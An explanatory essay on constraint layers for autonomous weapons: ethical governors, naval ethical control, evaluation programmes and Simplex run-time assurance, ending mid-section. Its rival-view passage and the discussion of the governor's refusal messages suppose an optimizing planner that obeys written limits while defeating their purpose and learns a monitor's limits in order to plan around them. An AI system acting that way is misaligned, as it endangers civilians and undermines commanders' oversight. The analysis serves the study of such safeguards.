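# Ethical governors and run-time assurance as constraints on autonomous weapons

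## Autonomous weapons and the argument for constraint layers

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that automatically track and shoot down incoming missiles. Newer examples include drones whose onboard software can find a vehicle and dive at it after jamming has cut the pilot's radio link. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, warned in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users will probably not know who or what such a weapon will strike, or when and where.

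Some engineers think they can reduce that ignorance without giving up the autonomy. They leave a flexible controller, perhaps a learned one, in charge of the weapon and add a simpler component called a constraint layer. This layer checks each action the controller proposes before the weapon carries it out, and blocks or replaces any that break a limit. The main designs are the ethical governor, which tests proposed lethal actions against encoded laws of war; the Simplex architecture, which switches from an unverified controller to a verified one when the system nears a limit; and the geofence, a geographic boundary that the weapon must not cross or fire beyond. Whether such layers can keep a weapon with broad authority bound by rules depends a good deal on the weapon and the rules.

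### The American definition and the 2026 dispute

Much of the debate starts from the definition in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The directive counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon is still autonomous if operators can step in and stop an engagement, in which case it is "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. The classification therefore depends on who chose the target, not on how sophisticated the machine is. A homing missile full of advanced electronics can be semi-autonomous, while a crude gun with a radar and a speed threshold is autonomous.

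On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to ask what would offset the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). The order also reopened several arguments about what the central term means.

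*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a hypothetical case at the edge of the semi-autonomous category. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The attack looks semi-autonomous because people picked the formation, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether the operator's original choice still covers what they hit. The directive doesn't specify how tightly bound a target group has to be.

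A second argument is about what the definition should cover. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue that officials still picture a drone or missile when they read the directive, although the target selection may actually happen in software that fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones at once. They want the definition to cover any agent that can select and engage targets, whether it sits in a munition or commands one. The 2023 text gives some support to their concern, since it exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". However, they use the idea of autonomy inconsistently, writing that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and, some pages later, that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

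The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 does not require a human operator in the loop, although a Pentagon official told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive there has always been one. The text defines weapons that engage without further operator input and sets out how officials may approve them. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Tan, American diplomats described this phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level varies with the setting. The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to make the requirement more specific. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that the committee's draft defence bill would oblige the department to build systems that human operators can supervise.

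In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) wrote that international forums had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, later told delegates preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that on 4 September the group had adopted by consensus a report characterizing these weapons. An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a human has set the parameters of the weapon's targets. Under that wording, a list of permitted targets, however tight, would not by itself make a weapon any less autonomous. Keaten (2026) reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* that on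 21 November governments extended the talks to 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules.

### Fixed rules and delegated objectives

All these definitions put very different machines under one name. Take an invented battery of interceptor missiles that guards a port.

In its simple form the battery follows fixed rules. The crew switches it on when a raid approaches. It fires at any object that is inside a marked sector, is flying towards the port at more than 200 metres per second, gives no friendly reply to an electronic identification query and will arrive within 60 seconds. If several objects qualify, it fires first at the one that will arrive soonest. The crew does not know which missiles will come, but anyone who reads the four conditions can work out whether the battery would fire at any given radar track. Under the American definition, the battery is an autonomous weapon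 of a familiar kind. The directive exempts it from the senior review that most new autonomous weapons need, so long as an operator supervises it and it defends a staffed installation against objects rather than people.

A planning system could instead control the same launchers, along with jammers, scout drones and a few long-range missiles, with the four conditions replaced by an order to keep the port open for the next thirty days. The planner might save interceptors by jamming cheap drones. It might move a launcher to where it predicts the next raid, or destroy the truck that launches the drones from forty kilometres inland. It would choose the truck, which nobody had listed as a target, because hitting it increases the number of days the port is expected to stay open. To find out what this system would attack, the crew would have to run the planner, and the answer would change whenever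 the enemy did something new.

The order to keep the port open is a delegated objective, a result the system is told to achieve by means it chooses itself. The thirty days are standing authority, which is permission to act over a period or class of situations without approval for each attack. Either can occur alone. A crew could leave the fixed-rule battery switched on for a month, and a commander could give the planner its goal and still approve every strike. Combining the two is the difficult case, and some defence analysts want to move in that direction. CSIS describes the autonomy that future forces need as giving a system a goal and leaving it to plan its own route, find the target and choose how to strike.

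### The rules of war

Both versions of the battery operate under the same law, set out mainly in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, of 1977. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the basic duties of distinction and proportionality as binding. Those duties fall on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, not on the weapon, so the weapon should be judged by whether its behavior lets those people meet them.

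Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. The status of a person or object can change. A civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting, and a soldier gains it by surrendering or being too badly wounded to fight. An ordinary building becomes a military objective if its location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time. Tanks and missile launchers are easier to recognise because they are military objectives by their nature. In August, ICRC (2026) proposed a treaty that would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature and prohibit those that target people directly.

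Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule sets no numerical threshold. It compares two different kinds of expectation at the time of the decision, so the eventual death toll does not settle whether the attack was lawful.

The duty to take precautions in attack applies before and during a strike. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and to choose weapons and timing that limit civilian harm. They must also warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

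Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how it may use force. They can be stricter than the law but cannot permit what it forbids. Commanders change them from one mission to the next, sometimes within the hour. Air-defence crews work under a compact version. At "weapons free" they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly, at "weapons tight" only at what they have identified as hostile, and at "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order.

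### What a constraint layer does

Directive 3000.09 already requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. This rule follows the pattern of a constraint layer, with a limit, a check on the limit, and a fallback when the check fails.

A constraint layer builds the same pattern into the machine. The controller, which is the planner in the port example, proposes an action such as launching two interceptors at a radar track. The monitor then tests the proposal against each limit: whether the track lies inside the permitted zone, whether its path and transponder signal match a civil flight, how many people live where the wreckage would fall, and whether the thirty days have run out. If every test passes, the interceptors launch; otherwise,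 the fallback takes over. The fallback may be a single action, such as holding fire and alerting the crew, or a simpler controller, such as the battery with four fixed conditions.

Let *x* be the true situation and *a* a proposed action. Each limit *i* is represented by a function *gᵢ(x, a)* that is positive when the action breaks the limit and zero or negative otherwise. The monitor has only an estimate of *x*, written *x̂*, from its sensors. It allows *a* if *gᵢ(x̂, a)* ≤ 0 for every limit and otherwise substitutes the fallback *b(x̂)*. The planner searches for the action with the highest value of *J*, its score for the objective.

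Engineers like this approach because the monitor's test does not use *J*. They may be unable to prove anything useful about a planner with millions of learned parameters, but the layer can be small enough to inspect line by line, and it works the same way whatever controller it monitors. Keeping a system safe by monitoring it in operation, instead of proving the whole controller safe beforehand, is called run-time assurance.

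A constraint layer that blocked every launch would satisfy all the limits but leave the port undefended. The Department of Defense's definition of failure rules this out, because it requires designers to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels while the weapon still meets its mission. A constraint layer therefore has to stop the forbidden shots and let most of the proper ones through.

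### The argument, and the rival view

A constraint layer keeps a weapon with broad authority bound by rules if five conditions are met.

1. The rules can be written as conditions a machine can check. Some arrive nearly in that form, such as a ban on firing beyond a line on the map. For "excessive" civilian harm, somebody has to supply a function *gᵢ* that gives the right answer across the situations the weapon will meet.
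2. The monitor can tell whether the conditions hold. When the estimate *x̂* passes the test, the true situation *x* has to pass it too, reliably enough for the stakes, even while an enemy is jamming the radar or disguising a launcher as a lorry.
3. A permitted fallback always exists. Whenever the monitor steps in, *b* must respect every limit itself, and it must not carry the weapon into a position where the next moment offers only forbidden choices.
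4. An optimizing controller cannot defeat the purpose of the limits while obeying them. The planner picks the permitted action with the highest *J*, and the people who wrote the limits must be able to live with what it picks.
5. The limits stay where they were set. A commander under attack, a software update or the controller itself could each shift a threshold, and none of them may do so outside the procedure that fixed it.

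If all five premises hold, the weapon takes only permitted actions, permitted actions respect both the letter and the purpose of the rules, and this remains true for as long as the authority lasts. The fixed-rule battery meets Premise 4 with almost no difficulty because it does no searching. The premise matters mainly when the weapon has a delegated objective.

Defenders can add that armies already work this way. A lieutenant gets a mission, a sector and rules of engagement, and chooses the means. The lieutenant is still considered under control even though nobody approves each decision in advance. On this view, a constraint layer does for a machine what orders and rules of engagement do for an officer, except that the layer acts before the shot and is not subject to fatigue.

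The rival view is that the layer restricts open-ended optimization without ending it, because the planner still picks whichever permitted action scores highest. Suppose the port's monitor blocks any interception that would drop wreckage on more than ten people. The planner may protect the cranes best by intercepting every raid over the same poor district, putting nine people at risk each time. Each launch would pass the monitor's test, even though no one ordered this policy or would have approved it. A lieutenant who thought of the same scheme would probably realize that the commander had not intended it, but the layer enforces only the limits someone wrote into it.

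A defender would respond by limiting the total risk to any one district. The critic expects the planner to find another gap in the constraints, and thinks that each extension of the planner's authority to more days or more kinds of weapon gives it more options to search for one.

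## The ethical governor as a check before firing

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, and his students built the best-known ethical governor with a three-year, $300,000 grant from the US Army Research Office. Arkin told Communications of the ACM, in *Ethical Robots*, that the idea was "a hard sell", though he was surprised that nobody laughed when he raised robot ethics at an Army strategy meeting. His group spent the first year surveying military people, roboticists and policymakers, the second designing the system, and the third building a proof of concept, which was running in a simulator by 2009.

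The ethical governor is named after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the machine within safe bounds. The software version is added between the controller and the hardware that steers the vehicle and releases its weapons, and every lethal action has to pass through it.

### How the governor decides

Suppose the controller of an armed drone proposes to attack a group of soldiers. First, a component of the governor called the evidence generator takes in sensor data, the proposed action, the boundaries of the mission area and any outside intelligence. It then produces a list of true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It makes a new list for each proposed action.

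The governor depends heavily on one of these statements, that the drone has properly identified its target. The sensors must classify the target, for example as a combatant or noncombatant, with a degree of certainty, and someone sets the required certainty before the mission begins. Arkin's group assumed that sensors would eventually be able to do this even in the confusion of battle. If they can't, the governor will base its decisions on false information, even if its rules are correct.

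The rules themselves sit in two databases. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, which apply on every mission, and changing them takes two people's permission. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. Each rule is either a prohibition or an obligation. It comes with a switch that makes it active or inactive, an explanation in English for the operator and a logical formula. One prohibition, which protects cultural property, has a formula that amounts to this:

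*target identified* AND *target near a cultural landmark*

If both parts are true, the prohibition is true and the attack is off.

An interpreter then compares the active rules with the list of statements, starting with the prohibitions. If any prohibition is true, the governor blocks the shot. If none is true, the interpreter checks for an obligation that applies, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, and the governor also blocks the shot if there isn't one. This requirement is stricter than the law, which permits attacks on lawful targets even if no one has ordered them. Finally, the governor estimates the damage.

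The whole decision rule fits in three lines. Let *E* be the list of true statements, *pⱼ* the active prohibitions and *oₖ* the active obligations. Let *D(w, r)* be the estimated damage from releasing weapon *w* at position *r*, and *T(N)* the damage that the governor tolerates when the target's military necessity is *N*. The shot goes ahead only if

- *pⱼ(E)* is false for every *j*,
- *oₖ(E)* is true for at least one *k*, and
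- *D(w, r)* ≤ *T(N)*.

The final component, the lethality permitter, sits between the controller and the weapons. It allows the attack if all three conditions hold. Otherwise it removes the lethal part of the action, and the drone carries on with its mission. The governor also reports to the planning software and the operator which rule the attack would have broken, so they can try something else.

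### The search inside the governor

The first two conditions are lookups, but the third involves a search. Military necessity, which here means roughly the priority of the target, is rated from 1 to 5. At 1 the governor allows no collateral damage, at 2 low damage, at 3 and 4 medium, and at 5 high. Since "high" is the top category, a target rated 5 passes this test however high the estimated damage, and only the prohibitions still protect the people nearby. Arkin's group described the values as purely hypothetical, which is reasonable in a prototype, but for a real weapon somebody would have to decide how many deaths count as "low".

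The governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and checks the release positions from which that weapon would do so. It discards any position that breaks a prohibition, such as one where the blast would reach a hospital. For each remaining position it estimates the "carnage", a combined measure of casualties and damage to buildings, and it keeps the position with the lowest figure. If that figure is within the table's limit, the search stops. If not, the governor moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. When it runs out of weapons, it blocks the attack.

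The order of this search matters more than one might expect. These are the figures the group made up for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Effectiveness against the convoy | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to noncombatants | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
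| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The noncombatant radius is always twice the combatant radius, which builds in some caution. But the governor tests the bomb first because it is the most effective weapon, and the bomb's circle of civilian harm covers ten thousand times the area of the Hellfire missile's. If the bomb has even one tolerable release point, the governor never tests the missile. It minimises the damage from the weapon it is testing, but doesn't compare that damage with what a smaller weapon would do.

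There is a military case for this order. If each Hellfire has an independent 20% chance of destroying the convoy, four of them would succeed only about 59% of the time. But the duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon, and a commander ought to decide whether to accept a 59% chance of success instead of 90% for the sake of bystanders, whereas here the order of a loop determines the choice.

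The constraint layer therefore contains its own optimizer. It searches a finite list for options that reduce harm, and an engineer could check its choices by hand. But like any procedure that picks the lowest of many uncertain estimates, it tends to pick one that is too low. Suppose that a hundred release points would each injure five people, and that the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of two. The lowest estimate will typically be close to zero. The governor would choose that point and record almost no expected harm, when the actual harm would be five injuries. Searching more release points makes the error larger.

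### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin's group ran the governor in various simulated situations and described two in detail. In both, a drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs flies a set route over two kill zones. It may attack gatherings of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside those zones. The targets have a military necessity value of 2.

In the first run, the drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral, and the controller orders an attack. The evidence generator records that the target is a gathering of troops, that the drone has identified it, and that it is inside the kill zone. It also records that the target is near a cultural landmark, because the group had classed the cemetery as one. The prohibition on attacks near cultural landmarks therefore applies, so the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason.

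In the second run, an enemy convoy stops in the other kill zone, with a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a parked taxi to its south. Attacking the convoy is not prohibited, and there is an obligation to engage enemy convoys. The governor first tests release points for the bomb, rejecting those where the blast would damage the apartment building or the hospital, which the laws of war protect. It eventually finds a point that spares both buildings and allows the attack, although the people in the taxi may die.

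In one run, being near a cemetery protected the soldiers completely, while in the other, being near a hospital only made the governor search for a better angle. The difference has no basis in law, since hospitals have at least as strong a claim to protection as cemeteries. It comes from how the group wrote the two rules, one about where the target is and the other about where the damage falls. Encoding a legal duty requires dozens of such choices, and a lawyer reading the English description beside the formula might not notice what each one does.

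The necessity rating causes a similar problem. The group first rates the targets' necessity at 2 and calls this relatively low, but later calls it moderate when explaining the attack on the convoy. The governor permits low damage at 2 and medium damage at 3. It would permit the attack at either rating if the deaths of a taxi's occupants count as low damage, but the group never defines the upper limit of low damage. The apartment building is a more serious case because no prohibition protected it. The governor ruled out hitting it only because the convoy wasn't important enough, and the table would have allowed the strike at a necessity of 5.

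The runs show that a separate layer can stop a controller's attack and report the rule behind the refusal, and that it can change a bomb's release point to spare a building. They are poor evidence of how well a governor would protect civilians, because the weapon data were hypothetical, the simulation supplied correctly identified targets, and the group gave no error rates.

The controller also made the test easy. The group had scripted it to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop, and expected a real controller to have ethical limits of its own. The scripted controller could not learn from refusals. A planner like the one guarding the port would receive the same messages about which rule had blocked it, and could use them to work out the limits and plan around them.

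### Arkin's case against the human soldier

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin aimed for machines that would behave more ethically than human soldiers, though not perfectly, and he thought soldiers' conduct set a low standard. His main evidence was a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

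Arkin gives six reasons why a robot could do better than a human soldier. It does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It may have better sensors than a person, and it may combine more sources of information in the time available. It has no anger or fear. It can avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency under stress to see only what one expects, which may have contributed to the American cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Finally, a robot working alongside soldiers could report their violations, and its presence alone might discourage some.

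The first reason is the strongest. Soldiers often fire early because waiting could kill them, but an army can accept the loss of a machine. The governor could therefore require more certainty before firing than anyone would dare require of an infantry patrol. The argument about emotions also has some force, because much unlawful killing is deliberate. Arkin lists revenge, punishment and the pleasure of killing among the motives, and designers need not build these into a weapon.

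But the survey supports less of this than it seems to. Mistreatment in that 10% figure meant damaging Iraqi property or hitting or kicking a noncombatant when it wasn't necessary. The governor, however, checks decisions to fire, and the survey doesn't show how often soldiers get those wrong. It also has no figure for robots. Arkin calls his results "very preliminary" and says it is too early to tell whether the venture will succeed. The problems he lists as unsolved include putting international law into a form machines can use and telling combatants from noncombatants, which are roughly the first two premises of the argument for constraint layers.

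The number of attacks also matters. Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013), who favour armed robots with ethical limits, concede in *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* that their critics have a point about this. Drones make missions feasible that nobody would otherwise have attempted, and some of those missions kill civilians who would have lived. For example, if soldiers wrongly killed someone in 2% of attacks and robots in 1%, but an army with robots attacked three times as often, wrongful killings would rise by half. Arkin leaves out this effect because he compares robots and soldiers in similar circumstances.

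### Writing the limits into the orders

Brutzman and colleagues, at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, wanted ethical limits on robots without waiting for the artificial intelligence they thought Arkin's project required. They meant computational moral reasoning and a software version of guilt, both of which the wider research at Georgia Tech explored. This criticism doesn't apply to the governor itself, since the prototype needed only true-or-false statements and a small logic interpreter. The more important difference is that the governor applies general rules to whatever the controller proposes, while the naval design attaches limits to each task in a mission, and people test the plan before the vehicle leaves.

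The software has three layers, modelled on the crew of a submarine. The lowest layer works the rudder and engines, like the enlisted sailors. The middle layer carries out manoeuvres such as searching an area, like the officers on watch. The top layer has the captain's place but only chooses the next task. It is a finite state machine, with a fixed set of states and a fixed rule for moving between them.

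In the group's standard example, an underwater vehicle searches Area A. If the search succeeds, it takes a sample there, and if the search fails, it searches Area B. After Area B, it meets a second vehicle and returns to its recovery point. If the sampling fails, it goes straight to the recovery point. The mission can unfold in eighteen ways, counting success or failure at every step, which is few enough for an officer to go through them all at a keyboard. The officer can then approve the orders and reasonably accept legal responsibility for mistakes in them. This is very important to the group because it believes nobody can fairly be held responsible for a machine whose conduct nobody could foresee.

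The plan includes ethical limits as extra yes-or-no questions, such as whether the vehicle is outside the hazardous area or still within the time window. Every answer must be "yes" before the vehicle begins a task and for as long as the task lasts. A "no" counts as a failure, so the mission moves to whatever the plan prescribes for failure. Each question must be one that a supervisor, a simulator or the vehicle's own sensors can answer, so a question such as whether the expected civilian harm is excessive would hardly qualify.

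The group picked a setting where that question seldom comes up. There are few civilians under water, apart from the occasional diver, and charts show most of what lies on the seabed. In the group's example of a dilemma, a vehicle is trailing an enemy submarine when the submarine escapes into a protected marine preserve. The vehicle either ends the pursuit and returns to base or refers the decision to its commanders.

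The group later made the design more precise in two ways. It gave a breach of a limit its own outcome, separate from success and failure, because a vehicle that has reached an ethical limit may need to respond differently from one whose sonar has broken. It also wrote rules that reject a mission if the vehicle has no way to detect a breach of one of the limits. These rules catch a missing sensor, but they don't measure how often an installed one is wrong.

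*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a joint project with the arms maker Raytheon, extended the approach to lethal force. It expressed rules of engagement as safe zones, periods of permission, time-outs and points where a person must approve the next step. Two of the four scenarios involve rescues at sea. In the third, a robot vessel chases pirates who are trying to seize a merchant ship. The vessel warns them first, and a human commander has to confirm who they are and order lethal force before it fires.

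In the last and hardest scenario, an enemy makes a hospital ship emit the electronic signals of a warship. One version of the robot force immediately sends a swarm to attack the hospital ship, which is a war crime. Another version first tries to classify the contact and needs a person's authorisation to fire. It doesn't receive authorisation, so it raises an alert and starts searching for whoever planted the signal.

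Brutzman and colleagues present this as a success for ethical control, and it is, but the person deserves most of the credit. The second version holds back because nobody has authorised the attack. A weapon with standing authority to attack wouldn't need that approval, and the scenario gives little reason to think it would detect the trick without human help. The first version is also easy to improve on, since it has no ethical checks.

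To stay testable, the naval design also limits what its top layer can do. People write every branch of the mission, and the top layer never looks for a better way to reach a goal. The group considers statistical pattern recognition and open-ended reasoning too unpredictable for that level, at least for now. This rule is sensible for a survey vehicle, and it avoids the problem of an optimizing controller by not putting one in charge. But it offers little to a navy that wants to tell a planner to keep a port open for thirty days, because people would have to anticipate every trick the enemy might try and write a branch for each.

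### From governors to benchmarks

Neither design appears to have reached a fielded weapon. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he got "little or no feedback" after handing in the project, and he couldn't say whether the Pentagon would ever use it. The Naval Postgraduate School tested its layered mission software in the open sea on two small unmanned submarines, *Phoenix* and *Aries*, but Brutzman and colleagues write that neither submarine carried ethical constraints. Missions with those constraints ran in simulation. In 2020, Brutzman and colleagues were still recommending that the Navy build ethical control into its common software for unmanned vessels.

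Some later research would replace the governor's table with something more flexible. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes a method for weighting considerations such as protecting one's own forces and keeping harm proportionate. An autonomous weapon could simulate many versions of a situation, derive the weights itself and then decide whether to fire. This would adapt to circumstances far better than five rows of fixed values. But a commander can read Arkin's table before the mission and know what limits the machine will apply, while weights that the weapon calculates on the spot are much harder to approve in advance.

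The largest recent American effort is a measurement programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research. In January 2024 its *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited proposals for ways to score how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. That December, DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, among them Lockheed Martin, Saab, the University of New South Wales and the research arm of RTX, Raytheon's parent company. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes a 24-month programme and likens the intended scores to the readiness levels that engineers have long used to rate a technology's maturity.

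DARPA says explicitly that the programme builds no weapons and designs no algorithms for them, so it isn't a new governor. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". The scores cover more than the law because they measure "military operational values", a broad term for the principles that guide military personnel, with following the commander's intent a central one. A system could presumably gain marks for obedience as well as for restraint, so separate scores for the two would be useful.

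*WARBENCH* (2026) tests language models on 136 military scenarios, some of which offer a tactically attractive option that the law forbids or restricts. These involve human shields, cultural heritage sites and infrastructure that both soldiers and civilians use. The benchmark tests whether the model complies with the law by itself, whereas Arkin gave that job to a separate layer because he didn't want to rely on the controller.

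*REBAR* (2026), which, like DARPA's programme, rates both ethical difficulty and readiness, tested a simulated drone agent in 215 set-ups at twelve levels of difficulty. Conditions such as rain, fog, altitude and the height of the sun helped determine the level, so "ethical difficulty" partly measures how hard it is to see. The agent classified the objects relevant to its mission well and usually accomplished the mission. But it scored badly on refraining from marking targets near civilian bystanders, even in the easier set-ups, and the researchers concluded that it should not be deployed where bystanders are likely.

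That result is useful and arguably more informative than either of Arkin's simulated attacks, because it measures how an agent performs across many conditions. But a benchmark is run before deployment. If a commander sends the drone to an empty valley and a family then drives into it, a low benchmark score won't stop the drone from marking a target beside their car.

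## Run-time assurance and the Simplex architecture

Control engineers have more experience than weapons designers do with monitors that can intervene during a mission. They have designed run-time assurance for aircraft, cars, spacecraft and robot arms, mostly to prevent crashes, and they support it with proofs and flight tests that the ethical governors never had. Their work is the best evidence that a simple component can keep a complicated one within limits.

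### Guarding a complex program with a simple one

In 2001 Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), one of his doctoral students, summarized the idea as combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the Simplex architecture with a sorting problem. A programmer has a slow sorting program that is provably correct and a fast one that is too complicated to verify. The programmer runs the fast one first, under a timer, and lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. A short, verified routine then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the check fails or the timer runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead. The user always gets a correctly sorted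 list, even if the fast program has many bugs.

The trick works because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting one. Steering an aircraft has no such check, since nobody can prove that a single command is the right one. Sha's Simplex architecture instead tests whether the simple controller could still recover the aircraft after the command. The monitor rejects the command if recovery might fail and accepts it otherwise. This check is much weaker than the sorting program's, because a useless or foolish command can still pass.

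Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has two sets of flight-control software. The normal set is sophisticated and tuned for performance. The secondary set comes from the 747, whose control laws had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary software can handle.

Sha also requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part run on time and work correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed could happen.

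### Allowed states and safe states

The state of a system, written *x*, is everything about it that the limits and the physics depend on, such as position, speed and heading. The allowed set *C* contains the states that break no limit. But a system in an allowed state may already be unable to avoid breaking a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial from the Air Force Research Laboratory, gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car is still in an allowed state because it hasn't hit anything, but with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it would need about 125 metres to stop.

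The safe set *S* leaves out states like this. Let *f(x, a)* be the state that follows when the system takes action *a* in state *x*. Then *S* is a safe set if it lies inside *C* and if, for every state *x* in *S*,

there is an available action *a* such that *f(x, a)* is also in *S*.

Only some actions are available because brakes and wings can produce only so much force. If a system starts in *S*, it can always take an available action that keeps it there, so it can stay within its limits indefinitely.

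More than one set can fit this definition. For instance, the states in which a car is parked clear of the wall form a small safe set. The largest safe set contains every state from which the system can stay within the limits forever. From any state outside it, the system will eventually break a limit whatever it does, so a monitor that waits until the system reaches the edge of the allowed set will often act too late. For a car at distance *d* from the wall, with speed *v* and braking deceleration *B*, the largest safe set consists of the states where *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*B*).

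### Switching and filtering

In the Simplex architecture, the monitor predicts the state that a proposed action *a* would lead to and applies one rule:

- if *f(x, a)* is in *S*, the action goes ahead;
- otherwise, the fallback *b(x)* replaces it.

The fallback itself must keep the system in *S* from any state in *S*. The definition of a safe set requires only that some action do so, but the layer can substitute only the fallback. Suppose the system is in *S* now. If the proposed action goes ahead, the test has shown that the next state is in *S*. If the fallback takes over, the next state is in *S* by assumption. The same reasoning applies at every later step and uses no facts about the controller.

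A run-time assurance layer that returns control as soon as the danger has passed may switch between the controller and the fallback many times a minute, which wears out machinery and jolts passengers. To avoid this, designers can keep the fallback in control until the system meets a separate condition for release, or they can use a filter that replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one.

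Let *h(x)* measure how far the state is inside the safe set, with *h* = 0 at the edge, and let *a*ₚ be the proposed command. A common filter chooses the available *a* that

minimises ‖*a* − *a*ₚ‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

where *α* is a positive constant. The condition allows the margin to shrink, but only at a rate proportional to the margin that remains. Take a drone that can change its velocity almost instantly, with *h* as its distance from a wall and *α* as 0.5 per second. At 40 metres it may approach the wall at no more than 20 metres per second. If the controller asks for 30 metres per second towards the wall and 10 sideways, the filter cuts the 30 to 20 and leaves the 10 alone. At 10 metres the cap is down to 5.

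A filter can search through all the available actions, so it needs only a safe set in the general sense, not one that a single fallback can maintain. But it has to solve a small optimization problem many times a second, and its designers have to find a suitable *h*.

### A turn at the boundary

Suppose an aircraft flies at 100 metres per second straight at a boundary that it must not cross. Its fallback is a level turn with a sideways acceleration of 20 m/s², which means banking at about 64 degrees and subjects anyone on board to 2.3 g. The radius of the turn is

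*R* = *v*²/*a* = 100²/20 = 500 metres,

where *a* is the sideways acceleration. The aircraft comes 500 metres closer to the boundary before it is flying parallel to it. If half a second passes between the monitor's decision and the start of the turn, the aircraft covers another 50 metres. The switch must therefore come at least 550 metres out. If the aircraft keeps turning, it flies a circle that just touches the boundary, and it can repeat that circle until it runs low on fuel.

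The necessary distance depends on the heading as well. If *ψ* is the angle between the aircraft's path and the boundary line, and *τ* is the delay, the aircraft is safe when its distance *d* from the boundary satisfies

*d* ≥ *vτ* sin *ψ* + *R*(1 − cos *ψ*).

By this calculation, an aircraft needs 550 metres to avoid crossing the boundary if it approaches head-on, but only 92 metres if it approaches at an angle of 30 degrees. An aircraft 300 metres away may therefore have plenty of room or be too close to avoid crossing, depending on its angle of approach. A monitor that measured only distance would have to treat both cases alike.

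The formula also shows how much depends on the monitor's information. If the speed sensor reads 100 metres per second when the aircraft is flying at 110, the monitor will switch at 550 metres, as designed, but the same fallback will need 660. The aircraft will overshoot the boundary by 110 metres.

### Checking the fallback's path in flight

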